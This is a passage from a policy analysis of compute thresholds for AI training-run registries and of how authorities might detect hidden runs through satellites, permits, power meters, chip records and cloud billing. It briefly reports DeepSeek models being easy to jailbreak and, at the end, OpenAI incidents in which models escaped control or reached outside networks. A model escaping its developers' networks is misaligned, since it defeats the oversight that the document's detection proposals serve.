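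His premise about scale was too pessimistic. A month later xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train, about 12 times its estimate for GPT-4o. But his point about use has held up well. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, "agentic inference capacity" (roughly, the capacity to run AI agents) grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. A registry of training runs would not record this growth.

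Caputo also pointed out that the EU's Article 51 lets the Commission classify a model by its capabilities instead of its compute. He doubted this would matter much in practice. Officials with limited staff need a clear cutoff to decide which models to examine, so he expected the compute threshold to carry more weight than the word "presumption" in the Act suggests.

### Small models that learn from large ones

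In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model can gain much of the larger model's skill with a fraction of the compute.

The compute counted under the law usually covers only the student model, since the Commission doesn't count the teacher's training. SB 53, in the text published by AGORA, counts the original run and later changes to "a preceding foundation model". A student that starts from new weights is probably not a changed version of its teacher, though no court has ruled on this.

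When one company trains both the teacher and the student, and the teacher exceeds the threshold, the law still covers the company and the larger run. The authority might not hear of the student, but it would know which company to ask. If a different company trained the student, the authority might not know whom to ask. In a 2026 letter to the US government, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of extracting abilities from its models through systematic prompting. Some researchers dismissed the accusation as an attempt to get Chinese open-weight models banned.

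### How many models exceed the thresholds?

As of mid-2025, Epoch AI's list of publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations contained 33 models from 12 developers. Another 22 were probably below that level, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule them out.

The compute estimates are least certain for the companies that matter most. Epoch AI calls its estimate "high-precision" for only 9 of the 33 models, and none of those 9 is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It gives no estimate for 8 of the models, among them OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It included these 8 because they performed well and their developers had enough chips.

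When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores. On models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, for example, used 6.4 × 10^25 operations. An error of that size would put the true figure as low as 2.9 × 10^25 or as high as 1.4 × 10^26, so an outsider can't tell whether the model exceeds the American threshold. The method doesn't work for reasoning models, because their scores also reflect computation done when the model is used.

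Only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 on the list, and the Claude Opus 4 estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 is speculative. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote that outside analysts placed only a few models above this threshold, and expected other major companies to cross it soon.

The number has probably grown quickly since. Epoch AI's median projection is about 30 models by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. For the start of 2030, the conservative, median and aggressive projections are 61, 235 and 528 models. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either deal with a large number of models or raise the threshold. A registry might need more entries than projected, because the projection counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one.

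### Chinese open-weight models

Four of the 33 models on the mid-2025 list came from Chinese developers: ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and two models from Zhipu. Their estimated training compute ranged from 1.1 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold and well below the American one.

The best-known Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, used less compute. Epoch AI gives 7.9 × 10^24 operations for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, slightly below the European threshold, and DeepSeek-V2 used about an eighth as much as Qwen2.5-72B. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that DeepSeek's latest models as of October 2025 were still below 10^26 operations. Newer Chinese models may have crossed one or both thresholds since.

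The DeepSeek case also shows that compute is only loosely related to risk. Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack, or to prompt into breaking their safety rules, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That weakness had little to do with the size of the training run.

### What a revenue test leaves out

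The state laws put most of their duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it defended exempting start-ups and smaller companies, arguing that they were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The exemption is reasonable for most small companies, but not for a start-up that has raised billions from investors and has few sales.

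Revenue also lags behind training, because companies usually spend on chips before they make sales. A company may be at its most ambitious while it still has little to sell. SB 53 adds to the delay by using revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales passed $500 million in February 2027 would become a large developer in January 2028.

California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may call for another law.

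Other proposals add spending to the test. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to have both revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) would require either $500 million in yearly revenue from AI or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development. The following three invented companies have each trained a model above 10^26 operations, and all their revenue comes from AI.

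| Company | Large under SB 53? | Large under the FRONTIER Act? | Covered by Anthropic's proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million revenue, $1.2 billion a year on AI | No | No | Yes |
| $60 million revenue, $600 million a year on AI | No | Yes | No |
| $600 million revenue, $200 million a year on AI | Yes | No | Yes |

No company in the table is covered by all three tests. The first company is the most worrying for a registry, because it has the money for several large runs and almost no customers who would notice them. Only Anthropic's version covers it. But Anthropic's version places no requirements on a developer that meets neither money test, however large its run, whereas SB 53 still requires a small frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a model.

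### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The recommendations go to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to adopt them. Reason Foundation doubts that the department will always be able to persuade legislators.

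The department must consult academics, companies and the open-source community, and it has to weigh:

- thresholds in federal law and international standards
- how early a developer can tell whether the law will apply to it
- how complicated that is to work out
- whether people other than the developer can verify it

The last item matters for undisclosed runs because outsiders who can't tell whether a developer falls under the law also can't tell whether a report is missing. The current definition does poorly on this item, since outsiders often can't determine a model's training compute or a private company's revenue.

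These criteria conflict. A test of a model's capabilities would indicate danger better than compute does, but nobody can run it before training, and an outsider would need access to the model. A company's total spending is easier to establish early but gives little information about any particular model.

The legislature also told the department to make the definition fit models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Read literally, this suggests that the threshold should rise as the largest runs grow. A higher threshold would make the law even less likely to cover the cheaper models that the legislature warned about in its own finding.

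### The October 2026 dispute over 10^25

In Washington, the argument over where to set the threshold became public in October 2026. On 16 October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked the draft in a post the next day, asking in the heading whether 10^25 operations is still the frontier. He said some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that the draft would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

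Anthropic lowered the threshold it supported from 10^26 to 10^25 over about a year. When it endorsed SB 53, it called the higher number an acceptable starting point but warned that the law might miss some powerful models. It proposed the lower number in its June 2026 framework. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal policy team, described the leaked draft as "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

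Sacks has a point about the compute threshold on its own. At the chip rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, which many start-ups can afford, and better chips will lower the cost further. The framework, however, combines the threshold with a test of revenue or spending. If the draft kept both, the rules would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development, and few companies of that size are start-ups in the usual sense.

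Safety advocates objected that the draft was too weak. The objection most relevant to thresholds in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) is that the draft is too rigid. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI without letting the Commerce Department set standards for outside evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. The FRONTIER Act starts from the higher threshold of 10^26 but lets officials adjust it by rule, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026).

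Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism. Cimino promised changes mainly to the override of state laws. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the draft's "risk thresholds", but these concern how much harm counts as catastrophic, not training compute.

Being able to change the threshold easily may matter more than where it is first set. At the threefold rate, a threshold of 10^25 today covers what 10^26 covered two years ago, and it will need changing again in another two years.

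### Other ways to decide who must report

One alternative is to test what a model can do. Heim and Koessler agree that capabilities are a better guide to risk than compute, and Anthropic's framework says a capability threshold may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train. A capability test suits decisions about safeguards or release, but it comes too late to trigger registration before training. The authority also wouldn't know that a model existed until its developer had tested it honestly.

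Legislators could instead define covered developers by their spending. Michigan's House Bill 4668, as Reason Foundation describes it, has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. At Heim and Koessler's price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations. As chips improve, the same sum will pay for a larger run, so the equivalent compute threshold will slowly rise. But spending is easier to verify than a claim about a model's abilities, because it leaves records with investors, banks and suppliers.

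A legislature could also lower the compute threshold on a schedule to keep up with better algorithms, but the list of notified runs would soon become very long. At the threefold rate, a threshold starting at 10^26 would fall to 10^23 in a little over six years, and at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 by May 2025, according to Epoch AI. Heim and Koessler also give reasons for raising the threshold. Research may show that models above it are fairly harmless, society may get better at withstanding attacks, and cheaper chips bring in small organisations that can't easily bear the cost.

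Another measure, effective compute, adjusts the number of operations for the quality of the algorithms. If a developer's methods were nine times as efficient as some agreed baseline, a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations would count as about 10^26. This deals with the problem in principle, but someone would have to measure the factor of nine, and developers keep their best methods secret.

| Test | Can the developer apply it before training? | Can outsiders check it? | What it tends to miss |
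|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Yes | Roughly, for released models | Efficient models; abilities added later |
| Falling compute threshold | Yes, if the schedule is public | Roughly, for released models | Less, at the price of many harmless entries |
| Effective compute | Only with an agreed efficiency factor | Hardly | Gains from secret methods |
| Capability test | No | Only with access to the model | Models that nobody has tested |
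| Revenue test | Yes | Often not, for private companies | Well-funded companies with few sales |
| Spending test | Mostly | With access to accounts | Efficient developers with small budgets |

Compute still seems the most workable trigger for a duty that only requires notice, because it is the only measure in the table that describes a particular run before it starts. The threshold could also be lower than for heavier duties, because an unnecessary notice would take a developer some hours of work, while the authority may not know a model exists if no rule covers its training run.

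## How could an authority find a large run by a developer it does not know?

An authority cannot detect an unreported training run from its own list of notifications. Speich and colleagues could identify unregistered clinical trials from the files of the ethics committees that had approved them, but no such committee approves training runs. However, a large run needs chips, a building and a lot of electricity, and the companies and officials who supply or approve these keep records. Some developers also release the finished model, which is evidence that a run took place.

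### How much hardware and power?

A cluster at the 2023 federal order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second needs about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

According to Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a server with eight H100 chips is rated at 10.2 kilowatts and in practice uses about 80% of that, or roughly 1 kilowatt per chip. Cooling adds between 30% and 110%. With Parshall's working value of 60%, each chip accounts for 1.6 kilowatts at the meter, and 100,000 chips account for 160 megawatts, as much as about 130,000 average American homes use.

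Newer chips need less power for the same computing. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has the computing power of about 18 H100s and draws about 18 kilowatts at the meter, or 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. A cluster of these servers at the threshold would draw about 100 megawatts.

The largest sites have similar ratios. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of power, or 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling and other overheads, which add 20–50%. Chinese chips are much less efficient. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, about two and a half times as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2.

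A developer who can wait needs a much smaller cluster. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed of 989 trillion operations per second performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day, so a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.9 million chip-days, whether the developer uses many chips for a short time or fewer chips for longer.

| Length of the run | H100-equivalents | Power with H100s | Power with B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
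| 29 days | 100,000 | 160 MW | 100 MW |
| 4.5 months | 21,000 | 34 MW | 21 MW |
| 1 year | 8,000 | 13 MW | 8 MW |
| 2 years | 4,000 | 6.4 MW | 4 MW |

The figures in the table assume 16-bit arithmetic, but most frontier runs use 8-bit, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Using 8-bit arithmetic doubles a chip's speed, which halves every figure except the length of the run. A developer with B200s could therefore reach 10^26 operations in two years on about 2 megawatts.

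However, a rival that starts later with better chips and methods will eventually overtake a slow run. Parshall applies a formula for the longest run worth starting, which gives a limit of about 4.5 months at the current pace of progress. A two-year run makes sense only if a treaty has slowed everyone down, or if the developer wants a particular dangerous ability and doesn't care about being behind the frontier.

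### Spotting the building

Satellite images are the only source here that an authority can use without anyone's cooperation. Epoch AI, which compiles the best-known public list of AI data centres, looks for cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Its researchers then estimate the site's power from the number and size of the cooling fans. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

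Permits often give more detail than the images. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute, and the application can include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Local governments hold these documents, and in the United States they typically put many of them online. Other countries have different rules, and some sites have no published permits.

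On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its list of AI data centers covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Its *AI data centers* page had put the share at 44% in September, when the list had 86 sites rather than the current 96. Most of the missing capacity is probably not secret, because the researchers give priority to large sites and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024. They acknowledge that sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing. An authority therefore could not treat a site as suspicious just because it is unlisted.

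Epoch AI's power estimates are fairly good. Where it had another figure for comparison, its cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure, though the researchers had tuned the model partly on the same data. The researchers have also made large mistakes, once calculating 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of chips, may be harder to estimate this way because they have no obvious fans outside.

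A second company, SemiAnalysis, tracks data centres by satellite but sells its data to businesses, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes. An authority could buy the data, though a journalist or small campaign group might not be able to afford it.

Satellite images are much less useful for finding data centres below about 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* reports a test of an automated classifier that found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a small number, but the cooling equipment gives a physical reason for the result. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre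 container with ordinary air-conditioning units. The one-year run on B200s in the table, at 8 megawatts, would be below the reliable range.

These limits apply to developers who make no effort to hide. For those who do, *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a seabed data centre at the upper end of that range would be technically feasible but uneconomic, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. Data centres in mines and other underground spaces would be much easier to maintain.

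### Reading the meters

A developer could also avoid detection by satellite by dividing the run between many small sites. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates constantly, so they need to be close together. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally, so an ordinary internet connection is enough.

Parshall asks whether electricity companies could find hidden AI computing sites in the United States. The smallest site Parshall considers has 16 H100 chips, the most that a treaty proposed by the research institute MIRI would leave unregistered. It draws about 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 households, so it would be hard to hide in a private home.

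A shop or office with its own meter isn't a much better place to hide a training run. Most businesses use far more power in the day than at night, so their average load is typically about half of their peak, while a training site's load stays nearly the same around the clock. Of 796 measured buildings with an average load of at least 50 kilowatts, only six had an average above 90% of their peak. An inspector could visit the few buildings with such steady loads.

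Utilities have already found hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that they had 4,000 sites, each using 20–40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power it sent into each part of the network with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. But this method would not find a developer who pays for its power, because the meters would record all of it. The utility would have to notice the developer's pattern of use instead.

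The developer could disguise the pattern by placing the chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips, and counts about 235,000 such places in the United States for a 16-chip site. A run of 10^26 operations in two years would need about 131 sites, or about 300 if the developer kept to the treaty's limit on memory. With 131, a random inspection has a chance of about 1 in 1,800 of finding one. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would need roughly:

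3 ÷ (131 ÷ 235,000) ≈ 5,400 visits

That is about 2,700 a year. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded, because the inspectors accept a 1 in 20 chance of failure. Parshall's more exact figure is 2,649. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

The search gets harder as the threshold falls. A run of 10^25 operations, the European threshold, would need only 13 such sites, and finding one would take about 24,000 inspections a year. If the developer chose very large hosts, that would rise to about 40,000. A much larger run on one site is easier to find. Reaching 10^27 operations in two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, and only around fifty industrial sites in the country use enough power to hide that demand.

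Parshall's figures rest on the assumptions that inspectors always recognise the machines when they visit the right address, that the meters are accurate, and that the power comes from the grid. They also rest on the assumption that the country is willing to search thousands of businesses that have done nothing suspicious. US law gives commercial customers less protection from searches than households, but an inspection programme on this scale would still be hard to justify just to enforce a duty to notify. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued after Sacramento's electricity company gave the police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average.

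### Following the chips

Some researchers would rather track chips than look for data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that dangerous data centres may be impossible to detect reliably. They cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, many of which could host part of a training run split across sites. They also note that the energy efficiency of chips improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, computing that takes 1 kilowatt today would need about 240 watts in three years.

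Chipmakers know their direct customers, and customs offices know what crosses the border, but the public has less information. Epoch AI's totals come from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI used such data to link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. According to the paper, further work could trace many of these but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A cluster at the old federal threshold needs a tenth as many chips, or fewer if they are newer.

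Chip smuggling is a good test of sales records, because US export controls already require sellers to check their customers and give officials a strong motive to look for smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. CNAS (2025), a research institute in Washington, had earlier given a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone.

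Public allegations account for fewer than 300,000 of the 660,000 chips, and courts have not yet confirmed most of these allegations. The rest of the estimate depends largely on how much smuggling goes undetected, which nobody can measure directly. Based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the diverted chips, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The total is uncertain, but the confirmed and alleged cases alone involve enough chips for several large clusters.

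Comparing two sets of records can reveal missing chips, as it did with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch AI cites, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found only about 86,000. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, enough for a cluster above the old federal threshold. It also considers it possible that none of them reached China. The comparison did not show where the missing chips were or whether anyone was training a model on them.

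Trade statistics contain a similar mismatch. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Finding the individual shipments is much harder. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million in three years, less than half a per cent of the $3.2 billion gap. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents, and warns that its results almost certainly understate the trade.

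Licences to sell certain advanced chips to China now require the seller to document downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The Commerce Department drafted a rule requiring US approval for AI chip exports to any country but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). But export records would not include an unknown American company that buys its chips in the United States.

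### Customers who rent

A developer can also train a model on rented chips. The cloud provider then has the best record of the run, because it knows who paid, how many chips they used and for how long. If a customer rents 30,000 H100s for 98 days, enough for 10^26 operations, the provider bills them for about 70 million chip-hours, far more than all but a very few customers need.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department (2024) proposed a rule that would have used these records to find foreign developers. US cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security compared this with the "know your customer" checks in other industries.

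Providers would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The duty would have applied once the provider had "knowledge" of such a transaction. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that this included awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer if the provider had deliberately avoided finding out. A provider that billed a foreign start-up for 70 million chip-hours would have struggled to deny knowledge. The draft left the Secretary of Commerce to decide how large a model had to be, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

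The rule had some of the features that make gatekeepers effective in medicine. The provider, rather than the developer, would have made the report, and the developer could have avoided the provider only by finding another source of chips. But the rule covered only foreign customers, so an American developer unknown to the government could have rented the same chips without anyone having to report it. A foreign developer could have spread the work across several providers, each of which would have seen only part of it.

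The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) opposed the identity checks and argued that good cybersecurity practice would do more to deter abuse. It wanted the department to assess the costs for small businesses, and to separate the AI reports from the identity checks because the two came from different executive orders.

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024, and the Department of Commerce does not seem to have finished it. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists the consultation as being processed, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* entry describes the rule as proposed but not enacted. President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the instruction behind the training reports, but the identity checks rest on Executive Order 13984, which he had signed in January 2021. A White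 House notice of March 2025 continued the national emergency on which that order depends. The department could still require the checks, but it would need another basis for asking about training runs.

Even a finished rule would have had limited reach abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew hard drives full of data to Malaysia to train models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home (Fortune, 2025). If the data centre's owner is neither a US provider nor its reseller, American officials have no customer record to request. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a scheme of this kind, the US government can't know how China uses its computing power.

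### From a cluster to a run

Most of this evidence can show that a cluster exists, but not what it computed. Public databases list Colossus 2 and its estimated size. At 40% of its top speed, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 2.6 days, and a satellite image taken the following week would not show that the run had happened. Satellite images can sometimes confirm that a site is operating. Epoch AI judged one building at Horinger to be in use partly from the blurred colours of its moving fans, but the fans would turn just as fast if the chips were answering users' questions instead of training a model.

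The cluster reports under the 2023 order had the same limitation. Officials could have used them to decide where to ask questions, but only about owners who reported. The Commerce Department still has whatever companies sent it in 2024, but nobody has to update that information.

Frequent measurements of a data centre's electricity use can help distinguish training from ordinary use. During training, thousands of chips calculate and exchange updates in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, whereas users' requests arrive irregularly. Parshall cites Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), who could tell the two apart at a data centre's meter, and reports that the difference can also be visible further up the electricity network. Ordinary smart meters record use every 15 minutes or every hour, which is far too infrequent to detect the rhythm. The rhythm alone would not reveal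 whether the developer was training one frontier model or a series of small ones.

A released model is the best evidence that someone has trained something capable, and anyone can examine it. But it appears only after training, and a search of released models misses those kept for internal use, just as a search of published papers misses unregistered trials that were never published. Outsiders can at best roughly estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. A surprisingly good model from an unknown company might also be a modified version of someone else's, or a small model that learned from a larger one.

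| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and customs records | Chipmakers, resellers, customs offices | Who first bought the chips | Smuggling and resale; location; use |
| Cluster reports | Commerce Department, from 2024 only | Owner, location, top speed | Owners who stay silent; use |
| Cloud customer records | Cloud providers | Customer, number of chips, hours | Developers with their own chips; false identities |
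| Building permits | Local governments | Site, planned power, often the owner | Unpublished permits; the eventual user |
| Satellite images | Image companies, governments, researchers | Large sites and when they opened | Most sites below 10 MW; use |
| Electricity data | Utilities | Size of the load; training, with fast meters | Off-grid power; small sites behind larger customers |
| The released model | Anyone with access | That a capable model exists | Internal models; training date; exact compute |

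Only cloud records come close to what a registry entry would contain. A provider knows the customer's name and can estimate the operations in a run by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and their typical speed. To find a developer that uses its own chips, an authority would have to combine several sources. Customs records might show that an unfamiliar company had imported 20,000 chips, and a permit might help officials find its building. They would then have grounds to ask the company what it was training.

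### Proposals for checking

Researchers have proposed ways to check what known chips are doing without exposing companies' secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive detailed but anonymised usage reports. It also describes a proposal from Yonadav Shavit (2023) in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about the data or the model. Because a chip could also be busy serving customers, auditors would still need to compare the results with the usage reports.

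Heim and colleagues (2024) proposed a larger role for cloud providers, which would keep records for regulators, verify what customers claim to be doing, and help enforce the rules. This would cost less than employing a team of inspectors, since providers already collect much of the data for billing. But customers may not want a company that sells them computing power, and often competes with them in AI, to examine their work for a regulator.

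Both proposals start with chips in known locations. *How to Catch a GPU* found that the proposed international agreements also concentrate on supervising known facilities and pay less attention to finding hidden ones. It predicts that, as the threshold falls, finding hidden chips will be the first task to become impossible. It favours recording every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, which is currently feasible because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors. If the record of new chips were complete, officials would need to search only for chips sold before it began, and those would gradually become obsolete.

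*Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes, as an incentive, that governments let developers accumulate large numbers of chips only if they comply. A developer would then have to identify itself before buying the hardware, much as a drug company has to approach the FDA before selling a drug. This amounts to a permit for buying chips, a much heavier measure than notification. It also depends on agreement between the countries that make, sell and use the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* deliberately leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which could defeat such a system long before any technical limit does.

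An authority doesn't need to find every hidden run, provided that developers fear being caught. Parshall uses a standard result from arms control, in which a rational developer evades a rule only if the chance of detection is below:

gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A notification law allows the developer to train the model whether or not the run is secret, so a developer that doesn't notify gains only the value of secrecy. Suppose secrecy is worth $10 million and detection ends it. If the penalty were $365,000, the amount for a year without a company statement in New York, the authority would need a better than 96% chance of detecting the run to deter the developer, which none of these methods can offer. If the penalty were $300 million, roughly the European maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, a chance of a little over 3% would be enough.

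## Could a known developer train a frontier model without outsiders knowing?

Outsiders can use satellite images and building permits to find many of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's largest data centres, but they have much more trouble finding out what the chips inside are doing. A company with enough chips could train a frontier model alongside its usual work without looking any busier from outside.

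### Less than one per cent of a year's computing

Take a developer whose chips have a combined top speed of 10^21 operations per second. That is about a million H100s, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for the single site Colossus 2. At 40% utilisation, this fleet performs:

10^21 × 0.4 × (3.16 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10^28 operations a year

A run of 10^26 operations would take 0.8% of the fleet's annual computing capacity, so the developer could complete about 126 such runs a year if it did nothing else. Even a run the size of Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, would take less than 4%.

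The developer also decides how much of the fleet to use at once.

| Share of the fleet | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10% | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 5% | 58 days | 5.8 days |
| 1% | 289 days | 29 days |

A training run using 5% of the fleet would occupy about 50,000 chips for two months and draw about 80 megawatts, including cooling. A new site of that size would attract attention, but this developer's whole fleet draws about 1,600 megawatts, and the same chips would probably be doing other work if they weren't training this model. A fast electricity meter might pick up the regular rhythm of training, but a company like this trains models almost all the time, so the utility would learn nothing new from it.

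### How the public heard of unreleased models in 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Outsiders could conclude that a very capable model existed by early October and that OpenAI was already using it heavily, but they could not work out when OpenAI had trained it or with how much compute. The company might have pre-trained a new model from scratch, or it might have added a lot of reinforcement learning to a model already on sale, in which case there was no new pre-training run to discover.

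Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force at the time. Posting a model's proofs probably doesn't count as deploying it, so OpenAI probably didn't have to publish a report yet. It may have had to send the state a confidential summary of the risks of internal use, but it could have left the model's name, compute and training dates out of that summary.

If OpenAI planned to sell the model in Europe, it may also have had to send the European Commission a notice with an estimate of training compute. The public would not necessarily have seen that notice either. Outsiders might not have been able to tell whether OpenAI had filed everything on time or nothing at all, so the silence before 6 October is not evidence of a breach.

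Anthropic's case is unusual because the public heard about a training run before it began. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The dates imply that training would otherwise have started by about 20 December.

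No US law required Anthropic to report the plan or the change to it. A summary of internal-use risks could not have covered the model, because nobody had trained it yet. The quarterly federal rule drafted in 2024 would have required Anthropic to list the run in its notice of 15 October 2026, whether the run was to start in December or January. In Europe, the Commission may have had an estimate of the run's size by November or may receive one later, depending on how firm the plan was.

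Outsiders can't confirm the delay either. Anthropic said that smaller-scale research would continue, and it still uses its chips to serve customers, so its data centres would look much the same if pre-training had started in December after all. There is no particular reason to doubt the announcement, but checking it would require records from inside the company.

The public learned of other unreleased models because OpenAI lost control of them. After the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, the company acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of a model or a model reached outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November, alleging that it had failed to adequately secure and monitor its tests. The lawsuit, as reported, concerns security rather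 than an unreported training run.

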